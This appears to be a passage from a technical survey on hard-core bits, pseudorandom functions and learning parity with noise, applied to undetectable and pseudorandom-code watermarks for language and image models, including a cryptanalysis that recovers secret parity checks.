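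When the function publishes $x_2$, the attacker can compute the part of the parity that comes from $x_2$ but can't predict the part that comes from $x_1$. The full parity is the XOR of these two parts, so the attacker can't predict it either. The attacker could compute the full parity if the random mask selected no bits of $x_1$, but if $x_1$ has 128 bits, the chance of this is $2^{-128}$.

Depending on what $z$ contains, the attacker may be unable to check a candidate key and can then only pick one from the list at random. Ron-Zewi and colleagues state the theorem in a form that allows for this, where the attacker sees a random input and the secret is some function of it. With a list of $L$ candidates, an attacker whose predictor has an advantage of $\varepsilon$ recovers the whole secret with probability about $\varepsilon/(2L)$. Since $L$ is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, this is roughly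 $\varepsilon^3$, or one in a million for an advantage of 1%. So to protect the parity, the designer must assume that no feasible attack recovers the secret with even this small a probability.

A short leak can't help an attacker much, because an attacker who never saw the $k$ leaked bits could guess them correctly with probability at least $2^{-k}$. The leak therefore raises the chance of finding the secret by a factor of at most $2^k$, whatever the bits describe. A 20-bit leak raises it by a factor of at most about a million, which matters little if the original chance was $2^{-100}$. For a long leak, such as half of the seed, this bound is too weak to be useful, and the designer has to argue separately that the rest of the secret remains hard to find.

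### What the guarantee leaves out

The standard statement assumes that $x$ is uniformly random. Goldreich and Levin relax this to any distribution under which $f$ is hard to invert, but that still excludes a seed derived from a guessable password. The mask must be uniformly random and independent of the secret. The theorem does not cover attackers with unlimited computing power.

The guarantee also covers only the parity of a random subset of the seed's bits, not a specific bit, such as the 17th, or another quantity computed from the seed, such as whether a particular token is green.

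The guarantee applies only to a parity that the attacker hasn't seen. Each parity the attacker learns gives them a linear equation in the bits of $x$. With about 140 parities under random masks, they can almost always find a 128-bit secret by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. A system that reveals a new parity of the same secret with each use would therefore quickly reveal the whole secret, even though each parity was hard to predict beforehand.

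### Learning parity with noise

A system might instead publish parities after flipping some of them at random. Trevisan and Tulsiani (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 8*, present the proof of the theorem as a learning algorithm. Given access to any function that agrees with a parity $\langle a, x\rangle$ on slightly more than half of all inputs $x$, the algorithm finds all the possible values of $a$. So noise doesn't protect a secret from an attacker who can choose the masks $x$.

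Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem that remains when the attacker can't choose. There is a random secret $s$ of $n$ bits and a noise rate $\eta$ below one half. The attacker receives as many samples as they like of the form

$$\left(a_i,\ \langle a_i, s\rangle \oplus z_i\right),$$

where each mask $a_i$ is uniformly random and each $z_i$ is independently 1 with probability $\eta$ and otherwise 0. The attacker has to find $s$. Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do this when $\eta$ is a constant such as 10%.

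The noise in LPN is milder than the noise the Goldreich-Levin proof tolerates, because LPN errors occur independently at random, while the proof allows errors on the worst possible masks. But the LPN attacker can't ask about two masks that differ in one bit. If the secret has 1,000 bits, the chance that two random masks differ in exactly one position is about 1 in $10^{298}$, so the attacker can't realistically wait for such a pair.

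The samples also carry enough information to determine the secret. At 10% noise each one carries about 0.53 bits, so roughly 1,900 samples determine a 1,000-bit secret in principle, but computing it from them is hard. A crude attack on an $n$-bit secret is to pick $n$ samples, assume that none of them was flipped, and solve the equations. This works about once in 720,000 attempts for a 128-bit secret, which a computer would find within minutes, but only about once in $6 \times 10^{45}$ attempts for a 1,000-bit secret. Better attacks can only reduce the work required, so an LPN secret has to be much longer than an AES key to be equally safe.

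### From one hidden bit to a pseudorandom function

Even a single hard-core bit is enough to build a PRF. The intermediate step is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a random string.

The construction is simplest if $f$ is a permutation, meaning that every output comes from exactly one input. Kalai gives the generator

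$$G(x, r) = \left(f(x),\ r,\ \langle x, r\rangle\right).$$

It turns $2n$ random bits into $2n + 1$. The first $2n$ are truly random, because $f$ only rearranges the possible values of $x$, and the last is the hard-core bit.

A test that could tell this output from random could be used to guess the parity, which is the last bit. The attacker replaces that bit with the result of a coin toss and runs the test on the new string. If the test classifies the string as generated, the attacker guesses the coin's value, and otherwise the opposite value. The attacker's advantage in guessing the parity equals the gap between the test's acceptance rates for generated and random strings, and the Goldreich-Levin theorem rules out a noticeable advantage.

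To get more output, the generator sets the extra bit aside and feeds the other $2n$ bits back in. With $n = 128$, doing this 256 times turns 256 random bits into 512.

If $f$ isn't a permutation, some outputs are more likely than others, and $f(x)$ may not look random at all. Håstad and colleagues solved this by running many independent copies of the function and using hash functions to concentrate the randomness in their outputs. The Goldreich-Levin bit supplies the part that an efficient attacker can't predict. They proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

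Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had already found in 1986 how to get from a generator to a PRF. They use a generator that doubles its input and split its output into a left half $G_0$ and a right half $G_1$. The key $k$ sits at the root of a tree, and each node has two children, which are the two halves of the generator's output on that node. The bits of the PRF's input give directions from the root to a leaf. For the input 101, the path goes right, left and right:

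$$F_k(101) = G_1(G_0(G_1(k)))$$

The leaf is the value of the function. With 64-bit inputs the tree has $2^{64}$ leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 64 applications of the generator and doesn't require storing the tree.

The proof replaces the pseudorandom values with truly random ones, level by level. The $q$ function values that an observer sees depend on at most $q$ nodes on each level, so with $d$ levels the observer's advantage is at most $qd$ times the advantage an efficient test could have against the generator. A context of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 fits into 64 bits, which gives $d = 64$. For an attacker who sees the PRF's values on 24 million contexts, the factor is about 1.5 billion, so the generator has to be that much harder to tell from random than the PRF needs to be.

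The construction of PRFs from one-way functions is important because it proves that one assumption is enough for everything else, but it is impractical. With the generator above, each of the 64 levels takes 256 evaluations of $f$, so a single context takes more than 16,000. An operator would instead use AES, which takes one evaluation, but none of these theorems shows that AES behaves like a PRF.

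## Do hard-core-bit guarantees extend to language model watermarks?

The Goldreich-Levin theorem applies to any watermark whose seed no efficient attacker can recover. But it hides only random parities of the seed, which a forger doesn't need, so the marking rule can leak even though the theorem holds. An operator who also wants to hide the marking rule needs a different kind of watermark, and one-way functions are enough to build one. (The calculations below are worked here unless they name a source.)

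### Marked text as a leak

The theorem allows the attacker to have side information about the secret, so it also covers an attacker who has collected marked text, as long as no efficient attacker can recover the seed from that text.

A watermark that uses a PRF meets this condition, for the same reason that the PRF's values don't reveal its seed. An observer given either the PRF or a random function could use it to generate marked text, run a seed-recovering attack on that text, and check the candidate seed against further values of the function. If the attack succeeded, the observer could tell which function they had.

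This holds no matter how much of the marking rule the attacker has learned. An attacker who has tabulated all 50,000 green lists of a one-token scheme may still be unable to compute the seed, but no longer needs it to detect or forge the watermark.

A PRF can also reveal part of its seed. For example, we can modify a PRF with a 128-bit seed and 128-bit outputs by appending a random 128-bit string $s$ to the seed and returning $s$ when the input is all zeros. The result is still a PRF, because a truly random function would also return a random string at that input. But anyone who sees that output learns half of the new 256-bit seed.

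An operator could use the parities as the marking rule. A public hash function would turn each context and candidate token into a random mask, and the token would be green if the seed bits selected by the mask had odd parity. This would be weaker than an ordinary PRF, because an attacker who knew about 140 colours could find a 128-bit seed by Gaussian elimination. Marked text gives only noisy evidence of each colour, but the attacker can average out the noise when a context recurs. If each token is as likely as "good" was after "very" in the earlier example, 200 occurrences of each context would usually be enough to get all 140 colours right.

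### Contexts the attacker hasn't seen

PRF security protects the marking rule in new contexts, where a forger can only guess. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and a forger picks green tokens 90% of the time in familiar contexts and 50% of the time elsewhere. For a 200-token text to reach the detector's threshold of $z = 4$, about 36% of its contexts must be familiar. For a 1,000-token text, the figure is 16%. But forgers can choose words that keep them in familiar contexts, and if the context is a single token, every context soon becomes familiar.

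The input that the generator feeds to the PRF has to be new. Under SelfHash, a phrase that the attacker has never seen may still give the PRF a pair of tokens that the attacker has seen, and under Aaronson's rule an attacker can repeat a context by choosing the prompt. To hide its marking rule, a watermark has to use new inputs in every response, even when an attacker chooses prompts to prevent this.

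### The watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, built a scheme that does this. Their definition of undetectability imagines a distinguisher $D$, an efficient program that can look up the unmarked model's probabilities for any text. It can also request responses from a second system, which is either the unmarked model or the marked one, and has to say which. It may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier responses. Write $M$ for the model's probabilities, $\overline{M}$ for its ordinary responses and $W_K$ for the responses marked with a random key $K$. The distinguisher's advantage is

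$$\left|\Pr\left[D^{M,\overline{M}} \to 1\right] - \Pr\left[D^{M,W_K} \to 1\right]\right|,$$

and the watermark is undetectable if this is negligible for every efficient $D$.

Their simplest scheme marks whole responses. The generator writes a response normally, feeds the whole response to the PRF, and keeps it only if the first $b$ output bits are zeros. Otherwise it starts again. The detector checks the same bits, so it wrongly flags an unmarked text with probability $2^{-b}$. If no response ever recurs, the PRF's output behaves like fresh random bits, independent of what the response says, so discarding responses this way doesn't favour any wording over another.

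This is too slow for practical use. With $b = 10$, the generator writes about a thousand responses for each one it delivers, and the detector still flags one unmarked text in 1,024.

The scheme must also leave predictable responses unmarked, because they recur. Christ and colleagues measure predictability by empirical entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model writes exactly that response. A response the model would write once in a million attempts has about 20 bits. The simple scheme marks only responses with more than $6\lambda$ bits, or 768 bits when the security parameter $\lambda$ is 128.

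### Marking one bit at a time

The main scheme is much faster because it never discards a response. It treats text as a string of bits. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to give each token its own code. The generator writes each token's code one bit at a time and computes each bit's probability from the tokens that are still possible.

Suppose the model could continue with "grey" (40%, code 00), "overcast" (30%, code 01), "windy" (20%, code 10) or "wet" (10%, code 11). The first bit is 1 with probability 30%. If it is 0, only "grey" and "overcast" remain, and the second bit is 1 with probability $0.3/0.7 \approx 43\%$. Sampling the bits this way gives each word its original probability.

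The generator then works as follows.

1. It draws bits at random in the ordinary way. For each one it adds $-\log_2 p$ to a running total, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that bit.
2. When the total reaches $\lambda$, it saves everything it has written so far as a block $r$.
3. For each later position $i$, it feeds $r$ and $i$ to the PRF, which returns a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 if $u_i$ is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise a 0.

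The third step is the binary rule of Kuditipudi and colleagues, except that the block $r$ gives each response its own list of random numbers.

The detector needs $r$ to compute the same numbers. If $r$ were a running count of responses, the detector would have to try every count used so far. A random $r$ would have to appear somewhere in the text. Christ and colleagues avoid both problems by using the unmarked opening of the response as $r$.

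The detector doesn't know the prompt, so it can't compute the running total or see where $r$ ends. It tries every possible opening. For each one, it computes the numbers $u_i$ for the rest of the text and gives each later bit $x_i$ a score:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} \ln(1/u_i) & \text{if } x_i = 1 \\ \ln(1/(1-u_i)) & \text{if } x_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

A bit's score averages 1 if the key or the opening is wrong. If both are right, it averages $1 + \ln 2 \times H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution for that bit. This is about 1.69 when 0 and 1 are equally likely, and 1 when one value is certain. The detector flags the text if, for some opening, the total score of the remaining $n$ bits exceeds $n + \lambda\sqrt{n}$.

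### Why the mark is hard to notice

The proof first replaces the PRF with a truly random function. If this changed a distinguisher's output noticeably, the distinguisher could break the PRF.

With a random function, a block $r$ that has not occurred before produces numbers independent of everything the distinguisher has seen, so each bit is 1 with the same probability as in the unmarked model. The marked and unmarked responses therefore have the same distribution unless a block recurs.

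An attacker can't make a block recur by choosing the prompt. If the prompt asks the model to repeat a paragraph, the bits of that paragraph are almost certain, so they add almost nothing to the running total. The generator saves $r$ only when the text so far has probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$ under the current prompt. The chance that the next response repeats any particular earlier block is therefore at most $2^{-\lambda}$. After $t-1$ responses, the chance that the next one repeats any of their blocks is at most $(t-1)2^{-\lambda}$.

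Adding this up over $Q$ responses gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{Q(Q-1)}{2} \times 2^{-\lambda},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the advantage an efficient attacker can have against the PRF. For a million responses and $\lambda = 128$, the second term is about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the PRF.

One-way functions are enough to build a PRF, through a construction that uses hard-core bits, so they are also enough to build this watermark. The proof needs no other assumption about the model or its text. By contrast, Christ and colleagues understand Aaronson's guarantee to hold only if no two outputs share a passage of a certain length.

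*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* classes the schemes of Kirchenbauer, Aaronson and Kuditipudi as detectable, on the grounds that any watermark with distortion is detectable. This applies to Kirchenbauer's red-green scheme, but the other two can be distortion-free for a single response, and an attacker detects them by comparing several responses. The paper also proves that an undetectable scheme exists under certain conditions if a sparse version of LPN is hard.

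### How much text the detector needs

The scheme is undetectable for any text, but the detector works only if the text has enough entropy. Christ and colleagues prove that it misses a response of $L$ bits with negligible probability if the response's empirical entropy is at least

$$\frac{4}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt{L}.$$

For an 800-token response, $L$ is 13,600. With $\lambda = 128$, the formula requires about 86,000 bits of empirical entropy, but a string of 13,600 bits can't have more than 13,600 on average. Even if the model chose every token completely at random, a response would need about 32,000 tokens for the guarantee to apply. At one bit of entropy per token, it would need about nine million.

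The requirement is this high because the detector's threshold is 128 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text, where the total score of $n$ unmarked bits has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. An operator can lower the threshold without making the watermark easier to notice, since this changes only the detector and not the responses. If the operator accepts one false positive in a million texts and wants to catch about 98% of marked ones, the detector needs roughly 2,700 tokens at one bit of entropy per token, or 200 tokens at four bits. Giving common tokens shorter codes, as Christ and colleagues suggest, would reduce these numbers.

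Any undetectable watermark must depend to some extent on entropy. Suppose a question has a thousand equally likely answers, each with about 10 bits of empirical entropy. A sound detector flags hardly any of them under a typical key. To make most responses detectable, the generator would have to give the few flagged answers far more often than the unmarked model does. An attacker who asked the question 30,000 times would easily notice, because the unmarked model would give each answer about 30 times. Christ and colleagues prove more generally that if a watermark marks a noticeable share of responses with at most $t$ bits of empirical entropy, an attacker can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in $t$.

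High average entropy doesn't ensure that most of a model's responses can carry an undetectable watermark. For example, a model might usually end its response immediately but occasionally write a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but an undetectable watermark can mark only the occasional long responses.

### One changed word

The saved block also makes the watermark fragile. If someone changes a single word in $r$, the PRF returns unrelated numbers for the rest of the response, and detection fails. At one bit of entropy per token, the block is about 128 tokens long, so if an editor changes each token with a probability of 2%, the block stays intact only about 7.5% of the time. Replacing a word after the block does less damage, but inserting or deleting one shifts the position of everything after it.

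Christ and colleagues' second version can detect a passage taken from the middle of a response. Its generator keeps replacing $r$ with a more recent block, so the detector needs only two neighbouring blocks. But the detector has to try every possible start and end of the first block and every possible end of the marked part, which makes about 400 billion combinations for an 800-token response of 13,600 bits. With $\lambda = 128$ and the paper's constants, the first block alone would take more than two million tokens at one bit of entropy per token. The generator would never start marking an ordinary response, so a practical version would need different settings.

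Mazor, Morgan and Pass point out in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the scheme works at very low entropy per token but needs large blocks to remain unchanged. Later schemes tolerate edits to a constant fraction of the tokens by replacing the PRF's numbers with a pseudorandom code, but they rely on stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions, such as the hardness of LPN.

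### What undetectability implies for the key

The definition of undetectability doesn't mention learning the key, but it implies that an attacker can't recover the whole seed, because anyone with the seed could run the detector on further responses and see the mark. An argument that runs the attack twice shows that undetectability also rules out learning a single bit of the seed, or even guessing one slightly better than chance.

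Take any yes-or-no property of the key that holds for half of all keys, such as whether the 17th bit of the seed is 1. Suppose an attack guesses this property correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the property holds. Run the attack twice on separate sets of responses from the same system:

- If the system is marked and the property holds, both runs answer "yes" with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$.
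- If the system is marked and the property doesn't hold, both answer "yes" with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$.
- If the system is unmarked, there is no key, and the two answers are independent. If each is "yes" half the time, both are "yes" with probability 0.25.

Averaged over keys, two "yes" answers occur 41% of the time with the marked system and 25% of the time with the unmarked one. The attack on the key can therefore be used to test for the watermark without checking whether its answers are right.

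For the general bound, let $q_K$ be the probability that the attack outputs "yes" when the key is $K$, and let $\bar q$ be its average over all keys. Let $v$ be the probability that it outputs "yes" on an unmarked model. Suppose no test that uses as much running time and as many queries as two attacks combined can detect the watermark with an advantage greater than $d$.

Running the attack once is such a test, so $\bar q$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$. Running it twice and looking for two "yes" answers is another, so $\mathbb{E}[q_K^2]$ is at most $v^2 + d$. The variance of $q_K$ over keys is therefore

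$$\mathbb{E}[q_K^2] - \bar q^2 \le d + v^2 - \bar q^2 = d + (v - \bar q)(v + \bar q) \le 3d.$$

Now let $q_1$ be the average of $q_K$ over keys that have the property, and $q_0$ the average over keys that don't. The attack is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \alpha$, where $\alpha = (q_1 - q_0)/2$. Since each group contains half the keys, the variance of $q_K$ is at least $\alpha^2$. It follows that

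$$\alpha \le \sqrt{3d}.$$

| Largest advantage in detecting the mark ($d$) | Largest advantage in guessing the property |
|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$ | 1.7 in a thousand |
| $2^{-40}$ | 1.7 in a million |
| $2^{-80}$ | 1.6 in a trillion |
| $2^{-128}$ | about $9 \times 10^{-20}$ |

An attack that guesses one bit of the seed correctly 51% of the time would detect the watermark with an advantage of at least one in 30,000.

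The bound covers more than the Goldreich-Levin theorem does. It applies to any particular bit of the seed as well as to random parities, and to properties of the marking rule, such as whether the PRF returns a number above one half for a given block and position. It applies even to properties that no efficient program could compute from the key, because the test never computes them. If a property holds for more or fewer than half of all keys, the bound limits how much the attack gains over someone who answers "yes" as often as the attack does but sees no responses.

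The same argument fails for a PRF on its own. In the earlier example, the function returned half of its seed when the input was all zeros. An attacker who queried that input twice would get the same answer both times, but a truly random function would also repeat its answer, so the repetition doesn't distinguish the two. An unmarked language model samples afresh for each response, so a marked model can be distinguished from it if the marked model's responses keep revealing the same facts about the key.

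### What the two-run argument assumes

The derivation requires the two runs to be independent once the key is fixed. This holds if the generator is stateless, meaning that it stores nothing between responses that could affect later ones. The scheme of Christ and colleagues is stateless, but in SynthID-Text with repeated-context masking, the first run can change which contexts carry the mark in the second. The bound would need a separate proof for that scheme.

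The attacker also has to choose the property before seeing any responses. Once the attacker has seen them, some questions about the key are easy to answer. Suppose a response begins with the block $r$, and at some later position the model had a 30% chance of writing a 1 and did so. An attacker who knows this probability can conclude that the PRF's number for $r$ and that position is at most 0.3. The two-run argument doesn't rule this out, because a second run would almost certainly involve different blocks and give no information about the PRF's numbers for $r$.

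Such facts are much less useful than the entries of a green list because they apply only to text that begins with the same block, and the attacker can't collect more of them by sending the prompt again. A forger can still edit a marked response after its first block without knowing anything about the key.

The bound also covers only what an attacker can learn from the responses. The definition of undetectability doesn't give the attacker access to the detector or to leaked parts of the key.

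### Many users

A commercial service answers millions of people, and each of them can use one response to write the next prompt. The proof of undetectability covers this because a single attacker in the proof can choose every prompt. If attackers pooled 100 responses from each of 180 million accounts, the chance that any block recurs would still be below one in $10^{18}$ with $\lambda = 128$.

Robustness under the same conditions needs its own proof. Earlier definitions considered one response to one prompt, but an attacker could use earlier responses to learn which edits do the most damage. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) introduced a definition that covers the whole conversation and proved that the scheme of Christ and colleagues meets it. Even after any number of adaptively chosen prompts, an efficient attacker can't produce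 a text that keeps enough of the model's output intact and still escapes the detector. The scheme still doesn't tolerate small edits, because the blocks must survive word for word. An earlier version of the paper claimed that, for certain schemes, robustness for a single prompt carries over to many prompts, but Cohen and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim.

They also show how to trace a text to a user without giving each user a separate key. The operator gives each user a number and creates two keys for each bit position, one for 0 and one for 1. The generator marks a user's text with the keys that match the bits of their number. For a service with 180 million users, each number takes 28 bits, so the detector needs to test 56 keys for every text instead of 180 million.

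Cohen and colleagues prove that the combined watermark is undetectable if the underlying one is. Using 56 keys weakens the numerical guarantee slightly, because the advantage in detecting the mark can grow by a factor of at most 56. This bound comes from replacing the marked responses with unmarked ones one key at a time. If the advantage for a single key is at most $2^{-40}$, the two-run argument limits the advantage in guessing a property of the keys to about 12 in a million.

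Tracing text to a user takes far more text than detecting the watermark. The number of blocks that must survive grows in proportion to $L\lambda$, where $L$ is now the number of bits in the user's number. If the constant were 1, this would be 3,584 blocks, or at least 459,000 tokens at one bit of entropy per token. If up to $c$ users combine their texts to avoid being identified, the required number of blocks grows somewhat faster than $c^2$, and only one of them is guaranteed to be identified. Shorter texts can still be detected as machine-made under the same conditions as before, even when the operator can't tell who requested them.

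## How secure are pseudorandom-code watermarks at practical sizes?

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir hides its marking rule as well as its seed, but changing one word in the saved block can make detection fail. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) solves this problem with a pseudorandom code (PRC), an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the secret decoding key. A watermark built on a PRC remains detectable after random changes to a constant fraction of the text.

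Their proof of secrecy describes what happens as codewords grow ever longer. Real answers and images only have room for short ones. At those lengths, an attacker who holds the scheme's public key can recover part of the secret key and detect the watermark. For an image watermark with its usual settings, this takes about four million operations. (Calculations without a named source are worked here.)

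### Why edits call for a different code

Christ and Gunn simplify the older approach to a code in which the generator draws $\ell$ random bits and computes each later bit by applying a PRF to the $\ell$ bits before it. The detector counts how many bits satisfy this rule.

The code looks random only while no run of $\ell$ bits occurs twice, and repeats start to appear after about $2^{\ell/2}$ codewords. A larger $\ell$ delays the repeats but makes the mark easier to damage, as a longer context does in a red-green watermark. With $\ell = 20$, repeats appear after about a thousand codewords, and if an editor flips 10% of the bits, only 11% of the tests keep all 21 of their bits unchanged.

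A pseudorandom code (PRC) avoids this trade-off by hiding fixed relations among a few positions scattered across the codeword. Each codeword starts from fresh randomness, so the generator doesn't need a new context for each one.

### Hidden parity checks

Christ and Gunn's main construction, LDPC-PRC, is named after low-density parity-check codes. A parity check is a set of positions whose bits XOR to 0.

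1. The operator chooses $r$ secret checks, each covering $t$ random positions out of $n$. Written as rows of zeros and ones, they form the secret matrix $P$.
2. The operator chooses a random matrix $G$ with $n$ rows of $g$ bits, subject to $PG = 0$. This condition means that the $t$ rows of $G$ belonging to any check XOR to zero.
3. The operator also chooses a random string $z$ of $n$ bits.
4. For each codeword, the generator draws a fresh string $s$ of $g$ bits and a noise string $e$ that contains few ones. The codeword is $x = Gs \oplus e \oplus z$.

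The public key is $G$ and $z$, which are enough to write codewords. Detecting them takes $P$ and $z$.

Suppose $n = 6$, $g = 3$ and the secret checks cover positions {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 6}. The following $G$ satisfies the first check because rows 1, 2 and 3 are 100, 010 and 110, which XOR to 000. The rows for the other two checks also XOR to 000. The last column shows $Gs$ for $s = 101$. Each bit of $Gs$ is the parity of the bits of $s$ in the positions where that row of $G$ has a 1.

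| Position | Row of $G$ | Bit of $Gs$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 1 |
| 4 | 001 | 1 |
| 5 | 011 | 1 |
| 6 | 101 | 0 |

All three checks hold for 101110. If noise flips the third bit, the check on {1, 2, 3} fails and the other two still hold. The detector removes $z$ by adding it again, counts the checks that hold, and flags the string if clearly more than half do. Without $z$, the all-zero string would pass every check under every key.

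If noise flips each bit with probability $\omega$, a check on $t$ bits holds with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2\omega)^t}{2}.$$

| Positions per check ($t$) | Checks that hold at 10% noise | At 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 60.8% |
| 7 | 60.5% | 51.4% |
| 14 | 52.2% | 50.04% |

With 17,500 checks, the share that holds in a random string varies by about 0.4 percentage points around 50%, so 52.2% can be distinguished from chance but 50.04% can't. Larger checks are harder for an attacker to find but tolerate less noise.

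### From codeword to text

In the weather example, the first bit of the next word's code was a 1 with probability 30%. A PRC watermark writes a 1 with probability 60% if the codeword bit is 1, and never if it is 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 30%. The written bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. In general, if the model gives a 1 probability $p$, the match rate is one half plus the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so a bit the model is nearly certain about matches the codeword only slightly more often than chance.

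In ordinary text, the watermark can't set most bits. If each token has an 18-bit code and the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the watermark can set only the first bit where their codes differ. Each of the other 17 matches the codeword half the time, which makes the overall noise rate about 47%. A three-position check then holds 50.009% of the time, far too close to the 50% expected by chance for 17,500 checks to reveal the difference.

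*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, first published in December 2025 and later revised, reports this problem in practice. The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. Answers were 1,024 tokens long, which gives codewords of 18,432 bits. The detector found no watermark at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely). At 1.4 it detected the watermark in 60% of answers, but the text often mixed languages. At 1.6 and 1.8 it detected the watermark in more answers, but the text was nearly unreadable.

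Christ and Gunn also allow a coarser encoding, in which each token stands for one random bit. With the same two-way choice at every token, about 56% of three-position checks would hold, and 1,024 tokens might be enough for detection. But the codeword would then have only 1,024 bits, and a computer can try all 178 million possible three-position checks in seconds.

Protecting against deleted words also shortens the code. Christ and Gunn store each codeword bit as the majority value of a block of bits, which usually survives if a few of them are deleted. With blocks of 25 bits, the 18,432 bits in the DeepSeek test would hold a codeword of 737 bits. The proof for deletions also assumes that the model's word choices flip codeword bits independently at random, which *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* calls unrealistic.

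### From codeword to image

Image models are better suited to this kind of watermark. Models such as Stable Diffusion start from a long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero and gradually turn it into a picture. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song keep the size of each number but take its sign from the codeword. If the model draws 0.7 or −0.7, for example, the codeword bit determines which it uses. Without a watermark, each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the whole codeword fits without loss of quality.

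The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting numbers and takes their signs. In the cryptanalysis, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and codewords of 16,384 bits, the generator's deliberate noise flipped 1.8% of the bits, and errors in the backward step raised the error rate to 7.4%.

Gunn and colleagues mostly use checks on three positions. The image classifier they trained failed to recognise the watermark, although it quickly learned to recognise every other scheme they tested. They still warn that their parameters don't strictly meet the conditions of the secrecy proof, and advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

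### What has to be hard

Ignoring $z$, each codeword bit is the parity of the bits of $s$ selected by a row of $G$, and this parity is occasionally flipped. The codeword bits are therefore samples from the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, with a new secret $s$ for each codeword. If LPN is hard and $G$ is random, codewords look random even to someone who knows $G$.

But the operator's $G$ isn't entirely random, because some small sets of its rows XOR to zero. The planted XOR assumption is that no efficient attacker can tell a random matrix from one with a hidden set of $t$ rows that XOR to zero. Christ and Gunn prove that if no efficient attacker can detect one hidden set in a slightly larger matrix, then none can detect $r$ of them either. Whether the assumption holds depends heavily on the matrix's dimensions. An earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper used dimensions for which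 it is false, and they corrected the dimensions after an anonymous reviewer pointed out the error.

Another version doesn't need the planted XOR assumption, but it needs a stronger form of LPN. If $G$ has only about $(\log n)^2$ columns, it is statistically almost the same as a random matrix, because many small sets of rows in a random matrix XOR to zero by chance. Each of these accidental checks detects codewords as well as a planted one does, so the attacker doesn't have to find the operator's own checks.

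The undetectable watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir needed only one-way functions, but PRCs seem to need stronger assumptions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) reports that two recent papers show a PRC can't be built from an idealised hash function or from public-key encryption used only as a black box. The chain of constructions from one-way functions through hard-core bits to PRFs therefore can't be extended to PRCs by the usual black-box methods.

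### Recovering secret checks from the public key

An attacker who has $G$ can look for small sets of rows that XOR to zero. In the six-position example, they are easy to spot. The 18,432 rows in the DeepSeek test form about a trillion sets of three, but the attacker can avoid trying them one at a time with a method called meet-in-the-middle:

1. List the XORs of many pairs of rows.
2. List single rows.
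3. Sort both lists and look for values that appear in both. Each match gives three rows that XOR to zero.

For checks on four positions, both lists contain XORs of pairs. The lists can be short because the operator planted about 17,500 checks and the attacker needs only a few. With 18,432 entries in each list, the attack recovered an average of 8.8 checks, or 0.05% of the secret matrix. It recovered 5.8 for images.

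An attacker can use each recovered check without the rest of the key, by testing whether it holds more than half the time on suspected outputs. A few checks give little evidence about one text, but the attacker can combine results from several texts. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* tested 128 keys in each setting, with 16 texts or images per key. The last two columns cover only the keys on which the attack worked.

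| Outputs | Positions per check | Keys on which the attack recovered a check | Marked outputs detected | Unmarked outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Text | 4 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Images | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Images | 4 | 79% | 66% | 4% |

The model generated these texts at a temperature of 1.8, so they show that the attack works on the code but not that it would work on readable text.

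The 61% result probably comes from the choice of threshold. With 8.8 checks and 16 texts, the attacker has about 141 results. At the measured noise rate of 20%, about 60.8% of them should be positive, just above the 60% threshold. Detection looks better with four positions because that search used lists of five million entries, which should recover many more checks. The four-position image attack used lists of only half a million entries, out of about 34 million possible pairs on each side, so a longer search should succeed on more than 79% of keys.

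For images, the attacker also needs a model that can run the generation process backwards. When the attacker used Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of the operator's 2.1, detection stayed at 95%, but with version 1.5 it fell to 61%.

The next table gives the estimated computation the attack needs for larger checks. The third column is the number of possible checks, which the cryptanalysis uses as the scheme's claimed security level.

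| Outputs | Positions per check | Possible checks | Operations with meet-in-the-middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images ($n = 2^{14}$) | 3 | $2^{39}$ | $2^{22}$ |
| Images | 5 | $2^{63}$ | $2^{34}$ |
| Images | 7 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{45}$ |
| Text ($n = 2^{17}$) | 3 | $2^{48}$ | $2^{21}$ |
| Text | 7 | $2^{107}$ | $2^{52}$ |
| Text | 14 | $2^{202}$ | $2^{100}$ |

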